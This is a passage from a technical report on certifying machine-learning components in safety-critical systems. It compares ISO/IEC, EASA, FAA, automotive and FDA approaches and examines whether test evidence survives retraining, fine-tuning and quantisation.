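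Classes can also push developers towards the wrong model. Suppose a readable decision tree misses 3% of failing bearings and a neural network misses 0.5%. The tree is in Class I, so it is cheaper to approve, but it misses six times as many failures. ISO/IEC mention a trade-off between explainability and performance. A fair rule would credit the tree for being easy to verify but hold it to the same limit on missed failures as the network.

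Some systems don't fit the scheme at all. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with a neural network that adjusted the controls so that the pilot could still fly normally if some control surfaces were lost. Ladkin argues that such adaptive control does not match TR 5469's division of AI into a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it. The passage he quotes differs from the published text, in which the parameters hold the knowledge and the model uses them to compute an output. That wording fits a neural controller better, so his objection is somewhat weaker. But the type of controller he describes keeps learning during flight, and ISO/IEC's table does not provide for a safety function that does so, whatever its class.

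### The successor series and the car industry

ISO and IEC are developing a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements on the subject of TR 5469. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the original proposal for the series, explains that existing general standards do not address AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The proposal covers all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, and it treats machine learning in particular detail.

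In May 2024 ISO/IEC was planning a single document, but the project now has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for the first part, developers are to use the requirements together with the applicable functional safety standards. The series would therefore add to IEC 61508 without replacing it. Voting on the committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026, the latest recorded stage for that part. TR 5469 was still current in August.

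The scope of the first part mentions properties, risk factors, methods and architectures but not technology classes. If the classes become part of the requirements, the committee will have to decide who assigns them, at what point in a project, and what happens when a trained model is harder to analyse than expected. A report that only raises awareness can leave these questions open, but a company needs answers to them to show conformity.

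The car industry has already chosen not to rely on the classes. ISO/PAS 8800 states in its introduction that it "does not explicitly call out the classes and usage levels" of TR 5469. It also describes the technology class as depending on the AI technology, the complexity of the problem and the properties of the target function. This description fits the evidence from the six models better than a classification by method would.

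The guidance applies whenever a vehicle's designers could foreseeably allocate safety requirements to AI, either for a function itself or for a safety mechanism. ISO still accepts that ISO 26262 is sufficient for some AI technology, which it notes corresponds to Class I. A carmaker using a small decision tree could therefore follow ISO 26262, but it would have to justify this based on the tree and its task, because the specification provides no class label for it to cite.

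## Assuring the learning process or the deployed model

An assessor can examine how a company trained its model, or examine the model that ended up in the product. Of aviation's two main regulators, EASA asks for evidence about the whole process of learning from data, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers evidence about the finished model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, compare the two approaches from the manufacturers' side in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025). They warn that companies may have to certify the same system twice if the regulators don't agree.

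### Learning assurance

EASA calls its approach learning assurance, meaning all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The aim is a machine learning constituent (the model with its data processing) that meets its requirements at a specified level of performance and has sufficient generalisation and robustness.

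The idea of assuring the learning process comes from conventional aviation software, where engineers look for mistakes in each development step. In machine learning, the mistakes might be wrong labels, too few foggy images, or test images accidentally copied into the training set.

The definition assumes that a process without such errors leads to a model that generalises. This assumption is less reliable for training than for ordinary programming. A program works if the programmer correctly implements a correct design, but a network can turn out badly because of an unlucky random initialisation, even if nobody made a mistake that an auditor could find. EASA therefore also requires tests of the trained model, though it still regards the process as indispensable. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) writes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from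 the data and learning process" behind it.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the upper V as covering system design and verification, and the lower one as covering data management, training and continuous validation.

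For the runway detector, the steps look roughly like this:

| Step | What it produces | What developers check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements for the constituent and its operational design domain | Whether they follow from the system's requirements |
| Data management | Training, validation and test data | Completeness, accuracy and labels (objectives DM-07 and DM-08) |
| Learning plan | Choice of model family, learning algorithm and metrics, with a promised bound (LM-04) | Whether the choices suit the task |
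| Training | The trained model | Its performance on the validation data |
| Learning verification | Test results | The trained model's performance, stability, robustness and generalisation, and the stability of the learning algorithm |
| Implementation | The deployed model | Whether conversion has made it worse (LM-06) |
| Integration | The constituent inside the landing aid | The original requirements |

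All the other steps depend on the first, because developers can't judge whether the data are complete without a description of the conditions. Yet Werner and colleagues note that EASA gives no further guidance on how to define the operational domain and the operational design domain.

Most checks in the table concern something developers have made, such as a dataset or a model. The main exception is the stability of the learning algorithm, which developers test by retraining under altered conditions. Learning assurance therefore involves less trust in the training procedure than its name suggests. Under objective LM-03, developers have to identify the hardware and software libraries they trained with, but they have to qualify these tools only if they want credit for the claim that training reliably produces a safe model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the preferred approach is to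 rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model that goes into the aircraft.

Developers also document the path from the raw data through the training runs to each version of the model. If the landing aid later misses runways next to water, engineers can use these records to find out whether coastal images were missing, wrongly labelled or lost during preparation, which they could not determine from the weights alone.

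### ED-324 / ARP6983

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE is turning these ideas into an industry standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. The precedent is DO-178C, the airborne software standard that both EASA and the FAA accept as a way of showing compliance. If they also accepted the new standard, a company could follow one process for both regulators.

The first issue will cover only supervised learning and models that do not adapt in service, according to a presentation of the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground equipment for air traffic management, but leaves out information security and human factors. Companies cannot use it for functions that the safety assessment puts above design assurance level (DAL) C. The committee has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and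 B.

The draft also has a W-shaped process, though its two Vs come one after the other. The first V covers the machine learning work up to a verified model, and the second covers implementing and integrating that model.

| Process | What it produces | How developers check it |
|---|---|---|
| System and safety considerations | Safety requirements and an assurance level for the function | Existing safety assessment, with additions for machine learning |
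| Constituent requirements and architecture | Requirements and a logical structure for the constituent | "ML validation", a check that they are correct and complete |
| Data management | Training, validation and test data | "ML verification" against the data requirements |
| Model design | A trained model | "ML verification" against the model requirements |
| Implementation | Software and hardware that run the model | Existing software and hardware standards |
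| Integration | The constituent inside its system | Comparison with the trained model, then tests against the system's requirements |

Existing standards apply to each piece of software or hardware separately, which is not enough for the last two rows. Suppose one chip runs the first layers of a network and another runs the rest. Each could pass its own tests even though small rounding differences on the first chip change the second chip's output. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers can judge whether the installed model still matches the trained one only after putting the pieces together.

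The committee describes a deployed model as software that "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This fits poorly with another point on the same slide, that safety in machine learning means performance at agreed thresholds. A runway detector that misses 1% of runways can be "correct" only if its requirement permits that miss rate. Whether it counts as correct therefore depends mostly on the threshold, which has to come from the safety assessment of the landing aid.

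The draft may also emphasise generalisation less than EASA's guidance does. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise learning assurance under the draft as finding and correcting development errors and meeting the requirements at the required performance. Their summary omits EASA's phrase about sufficient generalisation and robustness. If the final text has the same wording, a company would have to show generalisation only as far as the constituent's requirements call for it.

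#### A missed publication date

SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from outsiders from August to mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June.

It missed that date. In June 2026 EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, shows it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. The worked examples, once planned for the second quarter of 2026, are now due in June 2027, along with a study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning. Even if the committee keeps to this schedule, companies will have the standard for half a year without examples of how to apply it.

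The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the document in time to support its own rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic concern, that the standard emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model.

### The FAA's case for judging the deployed model

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) separates the trained model from its implementation in software and hardware. It calls the model "just a mathematical function" and the implementation "entirely traditional".

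This division shows where traceability breaks down. In a neural network, the weights replace the detailed requirements that engineers would normally derive from general ones. Engineers can still check that the code multiplies and adds exactly as the weights prescribe, but they can't explain how the weights follow from the requirement to find the runway. With slight adaptation, existing standards can therefore cover everything from the weights down. An assessor can investigate the remaining question, whether the function gives the right answers, by examining the function.

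Pham (2025), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, takes the argument further. Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on AI, starts from the fact that requirements for a piece of equipment come from the system around it, whichever technology the developers choose. He concludes that verification should not depend on that choice either. (His slides carry a disclaimer that they offer only an engineering perspective.)

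Industry has good reasons to like this position. The AIA, an American association of aerospace companies, wants the same safety requirements for equivalent functions whether or not they use AI, and new rules only where existing ones leave gaps. A standard for supervised learning has to be revised before it can cover reinforcement learning, whereas a requirement to find 99.9% of runways applies to any technology. An assessor who tests the model also relies less on the company's account of its own work.

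Pham gives learning assurance a much smaller role than EASA does. He assigns it to the developers of the training software. The model's developers answer for its behaviour, the people who implement it answer for the software in the aircraft, and the company seeking approval answers for the aircraft's safety. The training software is often a general-purpose library whose makers play no part in an aircraft project. Even a perfect library will fit a network to badly labelled runway data, so assuring the library cannot replace EASA's checks on the data.

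### The six characteristics

At meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model that reliably meets its requirements. It expects companies to write requirements for each one and to show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues give these definitions, here in shortened form:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data |
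| Behaviour | The outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
| Expected error | A statistical measurement of the error when the model makes predictions |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the model's output is |
| Sensitivity | The change in the output when the input is disturbed |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid input values |

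The list doesn't name generalisation, but expected error largely covers it, because it corresponds to the out-of-sample error in EASA's formula. If the modelling data are the training data, precision corresponds to the in-sample error, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. A runway detector that is wrong on 0.5% of its training images and has an expected error of 2% has a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The FAA doesn't need the gap, because the safety assessment uses the 2%, and a requirement on expected error directly excludes a model that performs equally badly on training data and new data.

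Two other characteristics support the 2% error rate. Data completeness corresponds to the argument from coverage, since an error rate measured only in clear weather does not show the error rate in fog. The level of confidence could show how far the true error rate might be from 2%. But the definition is loose enough that it could also mean the score a network attaches to each answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. Companies would have to decide which meaning they are using.

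The FAA's definition counts outputs as unintended behaviour only when the inputs come from outside the operational design domain. A missed runway on a clear day would therefore count as intended behaviour, even though it is an error. The requirement on expected error has to cover such cases.

The list depends more on the process than the FAA's objection to ED-324 suggests. Data completeness is a property of the data, and an assessor also needs the data to measure precision. Someone who receives only the deployed model can therefore check at most four of the six characteristics. The list still lets developers decide how they work, as long as they can produce the data and the evidence.

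### Learned and learning AI

The FAA also distinguishes between "learned" and "learning" AI. Learned AI is static in service, because developers train it beforehand and assess the fixed result. Learning AI keeps changing while the aircraft operates. The agency avoided the terms "offline" and "online" learning because they might make readers think of an internet connection.

A landing aid that adjusts its own weights after each approach counts as learning AI. If it instead records images for later retraining, and the version in the aircraft stays fixed until engineers have assessed its replacement, it is still learned AI.

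The FAA prefers to judge the finished model, but a system that changes after every flight has no finished model, and nobody can assess each version before it flies. The roadmap accepts that assurance of such systems would have to address the learning itself. It gives this work a lower priority and projects that it will remain a research topic for more than three years. EASA and the ED-324 committee exclude such systems for now, so the current debate is about fixed models.

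### The Collins cruise-level network

The FAA's approach has had one well-documented trial, on Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. It only gives advice, so it is at DAL D, the level for failures with minor effects.

Collins chose the function because it was undemanding. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, as saying that the function was not a new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year.

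The two sides used an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant settle how to show compliance on a novel point. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins began with a white paper that contained three kinds of evidence:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the datasets, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings
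- test results that showed whether the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The approved issue paper records the agreed means of compliance, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. Being only one part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the rigour required of the network. EASA takes the same position.

Bezzecchi and colleagues see the case as proof that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. This is a little generous, since the agreement covers how to demonstrate compliance and does not approve a product. (One of the three authors works for Collins.) Ford told the panel that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice", but a third of the evidence in the white paper is about data and training.

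The function also avoids the hardest part of generalisation. Presumably Collins can still run the slower algorithm on the ground, so it can check the network's answer for any combination of inputs. Three million random comparisons without an unacceptable difference would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most one in a million for the chosen mix of inputs. This check would not work for a network that recognises runways, because no algorithm can supply the right answers for three million new images. The FAA's roadmap separates networks that replace a calculation from those that recognise images or perceive their surroundings, and the Collins case is evidence only about networks that replace a calculation.

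On the same panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which uses machine learning for obstacle detection, said developers must prove that their training data fully represent the weather, lighting and geometry of operation. Even a company working with the FAA therefore regards the data as a central part of the case for such a function.

### What a good process adds to a good test

A sound learning process can produce a bad model. In the earlier example of 20 pedestrian-detection networks, the one that missed 9% of pedestrians came from the same data, code and settings as the 19 good ones. An audit of the process would have found nothing wrong, so only a test of that network could reveal the problem.

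But a finite test can also pass a bad model, so it helps to know how the model was trained. Suppose each training run produces either a good runway detector, which fails on 1 approach in 1,000, or a bad one, which fails on 1 in 100. To be accepted, a detector must handle 300 independent approaches without a failure. A good detector passes about 74% of the time and a bad one about 5%.

| Share of bad detectors that the process produces | Chance that an accepted detector is bad |
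|---|---|
| 5% | 0.35% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 37% |

The test result is identical in all three rows. A company whose process produces bad detectors half the time would need about 325 further approaches without a failure to match the confidence in the first row. If both failure rates were 10,000 times lower, it would need about 3.3 million. Evidence about the process is therefore most useful at the highest assurance levels, where tests are least practical. At DAL D, where Collins started, a company can more easily use tests to make up for a lack of such evidence.

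But nobody knows these shares. An auditor can confirm that two people checked every label, but has to guess how much this reduces the share of bad detectors. A company could estimate the share by training many detectors in the same way and testing each one, and the objective on the stability of the learning algorithm partly covers this. Conventional software assurance also relies partly on faith in good practice, but decades of flight experience support it.

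An assessor also needs records of the development process to know the test's margin of error. The margin is wider if the company redesigned the detector in response to exact test scores than if it tested only once, and the final detector and its score look the same either way.

Some faults escape both checks on the learning process and tests of the deployed model. If nobody thought of volcanic ash on the runway, neither the training data nor the test data will contain any, so the developers will have followed their process correctly and the detector will pass its tests. Tests of the finished Airbus speech model revealed its failure, but only because somebody had thought to collect recordings with other accents.

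A finished model can be formally analysed as well as tested. Cofer (2023) reports on an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance neural network using Marabou, a program that can prove properties of a network for whole ranges of inputs. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the aircraft fails to turn away from an oncoming intruder at exactly the minimum distance. Random tests would rarely hit that distance, and a review of the training records would probably not have revealed the fault either.

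Such proofs need a requirement that can be written as a formula, such as "turn away if the distance is below 2,750 metres". Engineers can't write "find the runway in this image" that way. The FAA calls innocuity, the absence of harmful unintended effects, the largest challenge for AI. Tests alone can't establish it for a neural network that processes camera images, because they cover only the images chosen for them. For these networks, the FAA will probably need much of the evidence about data that EASA already asks for, and EASA will need strict limits on the error of the finished model.

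### EASA's proposed rules and the first approvals

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on trustworthy AI, its first step from guidance to formal rules. Its specifications correspond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation was to last three months, and the rules concern AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2).

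EASA's proposal covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The first issue of ED-324 does not cover unsupervised learning, so companies will have no matching industry standard for those models. Including unsupervised learning also complicates any rule on generalisation, because EASA's formula for the generalisation gap compares two error rates, and a model that groups unlabelled data has no right answers from which to count errors. Developers would first have to define another measure, such as how much the groups change when new data arrive.

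EASA's September 2026 conference paper summarises the framework behind the proposal. One question it suggests for regulators is how developers verify that the AI model meets "generalisation and robustness properties". This wording treats generalisation as a property of the model, whereas EASA's 2024 glossary attributes it to the learning algorithm. The newer wording is closer to the FAA's position. It also suits an approval better, because an aircraft carries one model. The summary mentions no bound or threshold.

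The second proposal, planned for 2026, is a large job because it must fit the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences, air traffic management, aerodromes and drone traffic, as well as all related certification specifications. The September paper does not include the second proposal among EASA's recent publications.

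Meanwhile, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to its announcement, the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. EASA is already drafting guidance for systems that learn by trial and error, while the industry standard for ordinary supervised learning is still unfinished.

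Companies can apply for approval before the rules are in place. By 2023, EASA was applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a single project where existing rules do not fit. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work contains guidance, the rule proposal, the MLEAP research and a study of professionals' views on ethics, but no approved product.

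## Whether evidence survives retraining, fine-tuning and conversion

Companies usually change a trained model by retraining it when more data arrive, adapting it to a new task, or shrinking it to fit a cheaper processor. The changed model is a different function, but the existing test results describe the old one. The hazard analysis, the safety requirements and the checks on ordinary software usually remain valid, and so do facts about the design, such as the number of multiplications a network needs. Measured error rates may no longer be valid, even if the company retrains the model and changes only the random numbers used at the start of training.

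### Retraining with a new random seed

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. In training, it usually determines a network's starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose a company trains its pedestrian detector twice, with the same data and settings but different seeds, and tests both networks on the same 10,000 pedestrians. Each network misses 50.

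| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by day, of 9,000 | 40 (0.44%) | 10 (0.11%) |
| Missed at night, of 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) | 40 (4.0%) |
| Missed overall | 50 (0.5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Expected miss rate if half of encounters are at night | 0.72% | 2.06% |

Both networks have the same overall score, so any bound the company calculates from it is also the same. But run B would miss almost three times as many pedestrians as run A on a route with equal amounts of day and night driving. The difference at night is very unlikely to be luck, since two equally good networks would split 50 misses this unevenly at most about once in 40,000 comparisons. The networks have at most 20 misses in common, so they disagree about at least 60 pedestrians. If the company gets approval for run A, loses the file and trains a replacement, it could end up with run B.

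D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. (Burton used the same word for an incomplete description of the task.) D'Amour's team trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary images barely helped to predict its score on the damaged ones. The standard deviation depended on the kind of damage, and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness.

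The same study has a more practical example than the classifier with 20% accuracy, which is too inaccurate to use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to recognise eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy about equally well. On photographs from a fifth type, their calibration differed clearly. A hospital that bought the fifth type could not have told from the ordinary test results which model to prefer.

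#### Newer measurements

The results of formal proof attempts can vary even more between training runs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they tried to prove that no small change to the image could alter each network's answer. Across the networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

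The accuracies were similar partly because training stopped once a network reached 99.4% on the test set. The verification program had only five minutes per image, so a missing proof doesn't show that a network is vulnerable. But a company that had reported a high share of proofs for one network could not assume a similar share for the next.

The company could train ten networks and install the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this turns the seed into a setting that developers tune, and that a network that did well by luck may do worse on other images. When they split the test images in half, the results on the two halves agreed closely for digits but only weakly for pictures of frost on Mars. Their objection is a good reason not to quote the chosen network's share of proofs as an estimate for new images. The proofs themselves still hold, because a correct proof about one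 network and one image does not depend on how the company chose the network. Picking the best of ten is fine if the company then measures that network on fresh data.

The choice of training run can also decide an individual patient's result. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical image classifiers in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Within the groups in their main comparison, statistical tests could distinguish only two models from the best one. Yet the 50 models disagreed on 1.2% of images in one blood cell group and on 50% in one breast ultrasound group.

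These figures include every image on which even one of the 50 models disagreed with the rest, so they overstate how often two given models would disagree. In one ultrasound group, accuracy varied by up to 16 points, but the test set was too small to establish that even this difference was real. A finding of "no significant difference" between an approved model and its replacement may therefore only mean that the company used too small a test set.

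Robotics has an extreme version of the same difficulty, because each test takes a physical attempt. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), one network trained on 100 demonstrations completed 6 of 10 attempts, while another with a different seed completed none, and none again in a repeat test. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed's network completed 3 attempts and the second seed's completed 7, but the latter completed only 2 when retested six days later. Ten attempts are too few to separate the effect of the seed from that of the day.

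#### Properties that every run shares

Some evidence survives retraining with a new random seed. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares ordinary networks with equivariant ones, whose architecture guarantees that rotating the input rotates the output by the same angle, on the task of pushing a block into position. Across five independent training runs, unfamiliar orientations changed the equivariant networks' average error by between −3.8 and +0.3 degrees and increased the ordinary networks' error by 4.5 to 15.2 degrees.

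Five good runs out of five are weak evidence by themselves, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a procedure that fails up to 45% of the time. The mathematical guarantee is a much better reason to expect the same result from a sixth run, because it holds for any weights. However, it covers only the effect of rotating the input. The special networks were still off by 10 degrees on average, and a company would have to measure that error again for each new network.

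### Retraining on new data

New data change the training set, so the company has to check the labels and look for gaps again, as well as repeat its performance tests. Decision thresholds are particularly unlikely to carry over, as the second sepsis model showed when its results varied widely between hospitals.

A retrained model can make fewer mistakes overall and still make new ones. Suppose the approved detector misses 50 pedestrians in a test and the retrained one misses 40. The retrained detector may have fixed 11 misses and introduced 1, which would be good evidence of an improvement. It may also have fixed 40 and introduced 30. The difference of 10 could then easily be due to chance, and the retrained detector would miss 30 pedestrians that the approved one detected. Developers can tell the two cases apart only by comparing the detectors' results for each pedestrian.

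Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a network with a larger one of the same design. Average accuracy on chest X-rays fell only from 83.0% to 82.8%, but 5.2% of the images entered or left the group on which all 50 runs agreed.

Retraining one model can also invalidate evidence about another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and System C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. System A's supplier retrains it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. System C has not changed, but the estimates it receives no longer mean what they meant when it was tested, so it may miss patients who are getting worse.

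### Fine-tuning a pre-trained model

Many developers start with a network already trained on a large, general dataset and continue training it on a smaller one for their own task. This second stage is called fine-tuning. In image networks, developers often freeze the early layers, which detect edges and colours, and train only the later ones.

The experiments give little support for the idea that evidence for the original network carries over along with its early layers. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned one large pre-trained network 30 times. The resulting networks averaged 46% accuracy on images with very low contrast, compared with 9% for the smaller networks trained from scratch, so they were far more robust. But the standard deviation between runs on those images was 1.9 points, about 20 times the figure for ordinary images.

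*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar check on a language model. When the fine-tuning was repeated with only the seed changed, the results varied by roughly twice the usually quoted error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions. If that error bar is one point and the variation between runs is two, the combined uncertainty about the next model is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points. Variation between runs also weakens claims that one method beats another. According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), it raises the amount of evidence needed to show that one medical imaging model outperforms another.

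In the robot study, versions of the pre-trained model π0.5 fine-tuned with different random seeds showed no detectable difference in performance. Pre-training may make results less sensitive to the seed, but tests of ten attempts could only detect large differences.

Runs that start from one pre-trained network also inherit its faults. If that network has never learned to recognise wheelchairs, 30 fine-tuned versions may all miss the same wheelchair user, and their agreement would look like reliability. Lockfisch and colleagues started all their networks from the same ImageNet weights and found images that every run got wrong.

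#### Test data that the supplier may have used

The supplier of a general-purpose model may have trained it on billions of images or documents from the web and may not publish a list of them. A product developer can keep its test data out of fine-tuning but can't tell whether the supplier trained the model on that data. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 test images were in the supplier's training data, and the model is wrong on 0.1% of those and 2% of the rest. The developer would measure an error rate of about 1.4%, although the rate on new images is 2%.

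Pre-training sets most of the model's weights, so it has to count as part of development when a company decides which data are unseen. EASA also applies its check for overlap between training and test data to bought-in models, but the developer can't carry out the check without the supplier's records.

The best remedy is to test on images collected after the supplier has frozen the model. These can't have been in its training data, although they may show the same streets. Private images that never left the developer's company are nearly as good. Both safeguards can fail when the supplier releases a new version, because that version's training data may include images that the developer has since published or sent to the supplier's servers for processing.

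EASA accepts the supplier's documentation as evidence for objectives LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11. If the documentation is insufficient, the product developer has to meet these objectives, which is hard without the training data or code. All the learning objectives, from LM-01 to LM-15, apply to fine-tuned models. Developers also have to analyse any unused functions of the original model and prepare to deactivate them. This rule is sensible for a software library, but a network that uses the same weights for every task may have no separate function to deactivate.

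### Converting and compressing a model

A trained network usually stores each weight in 32 bits. Quantisation rounds the weights, and often the intermediate results, to 8 or even 4 bits, so that the network runs faster and uses less memory.

Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) converted a ship detector to 8-bit precision for a processor suited to satellites (*AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*).

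| | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Ships missed | 267 | 394 |
| Share of ships found | 83.8% | 76.1% |
| False alarms | 236 | 198 |
| Share of detections that were real ships | 85.4% | 86.4% |

The number of missed ships rose by almost half. Conversion had mainly lowered the detector's confidence, so more ships fell below the reporting threshold of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.10, the converted detector missed about 17% of ships, close to the original 16%, but raised more false alarms. The detector had therefore largely kept its ability to tell ships from sea, but a company that had approved it for its low miss rate would have to choose a new threshold and measure both misses and false alarms again.

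Ordinary tests can miss most of the damage. Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, rounded the weights of several image classifiers to 4 bits. One of them, DeiT-small, had these accuracies:

| Test images | 32 bits | 4 bits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.85% | 78.94% | −0.91 |
| Severe random noise | 33.18% | 28.88% | −4.30 |
| Very low contrast | 39.46% | 33.84% | −5.62 |

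These are among the worst cases in the study. Another network, ResNet-50, lost only 0.15 points under one kind of severe noise, but its file had shrunk by just 7%, so the conversion had changed little of the network. A company that repeated only its ordinary test on DeiT-small would see a loss of less than one point and might keep its old robustness results, which would then be several points too high. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues recovered about half of the loss at low contrast by training a small extra component, which needs its own tests because it is newly trained.

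Conversion has an advantage over the other changes because the company still has the original model to compare with. The two versions' error rates can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which they give different answers. If the original is wrong on 2% of images and the converted version disagrees with it on 0.1%, the converted version is wrong on at most 2.1%. The comparison needs no labels, so the company can run it on millions of camera images. This limit on the error rate holds only for the mix of images compared, and the results for DeiT-small show why that mix should include images with noise and poor contrast.

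### What the rules require

#### Aviation

EASA has the most detailed rules. Under LM-07, developers provide evidence that the training process is reproducible. A company could fix the seed and show that a second run produces identical weights, but this would provide no evidence about other seeds. EASA's explanation links reproducibility to choosing a model family with low variance, which suggests a stricter requirement that separate runs produce similar models. Even then, runs A and B would pass if the company compared only their overall miss rates.

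Under LM-11, on the stability of the learning algorithm, EASA says only that developers "may" consider random initialisation, so training with several seeds appears to be optional. Given the experiments, using several seeds should be standard for any network the company expects to retrain.

For conversion, LM-06 requires developers to document changes such as pruning and quantisation and to assess their effect on the model. IMP-04 requires them to identify and validate every transformation after training, and to handle any that alters behaviour or performance as part of training. The boundary between training and implementation is unclear, because EASA gives quantisation as an example under LM-06 but also lists the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format, among the changes developers may make during implementation. Developers have to use the tolerances they set under IMP-01 to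 decide where such a change belongs. Other objectives require new tests of the converted model's performance, stability and robustness.

The agency also specifies which objectives a company must meet again when it reuses an approved model:

| Change | Data | Training | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New place of use, such as another airport | Mostly again | Again from LM-04 onwards | Nearly all again |
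| New task, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Again | Again | Again |
| New version of the training software | Final check only | Again | Again |
| New processor in the aircraft | Final check only | Carries over, apart from a final check | Again |

The table doesn't cover retraining with a new seed and the same software. The closest case is a new version of the training software, for which all the training objectives apply again. They should also apply again for a new seed, because it can change the function just as much. Bezzecchi and colleagues confirm that an approval does not carry over automatically when the processor or the development environment changes.

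#### Cars

ISO/PAS 8800 covers retraining in a clause called "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". The order implies that a retrained model should be validated and approved again before it goes into customers' cars. ISO's free contents list does not show who gives the new approval or how much of the old evidence still counts. The periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument then has to cover changes in the model as well as changes on the road.

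#### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get certain changes authorised in advance. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency recommends a plan in three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, validating and implementing them, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures
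- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA (2025) kept these parts in the current version. It reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the agency wants a plan to include only a limited number of specific modifications. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point out that other changes can still require a new submission.

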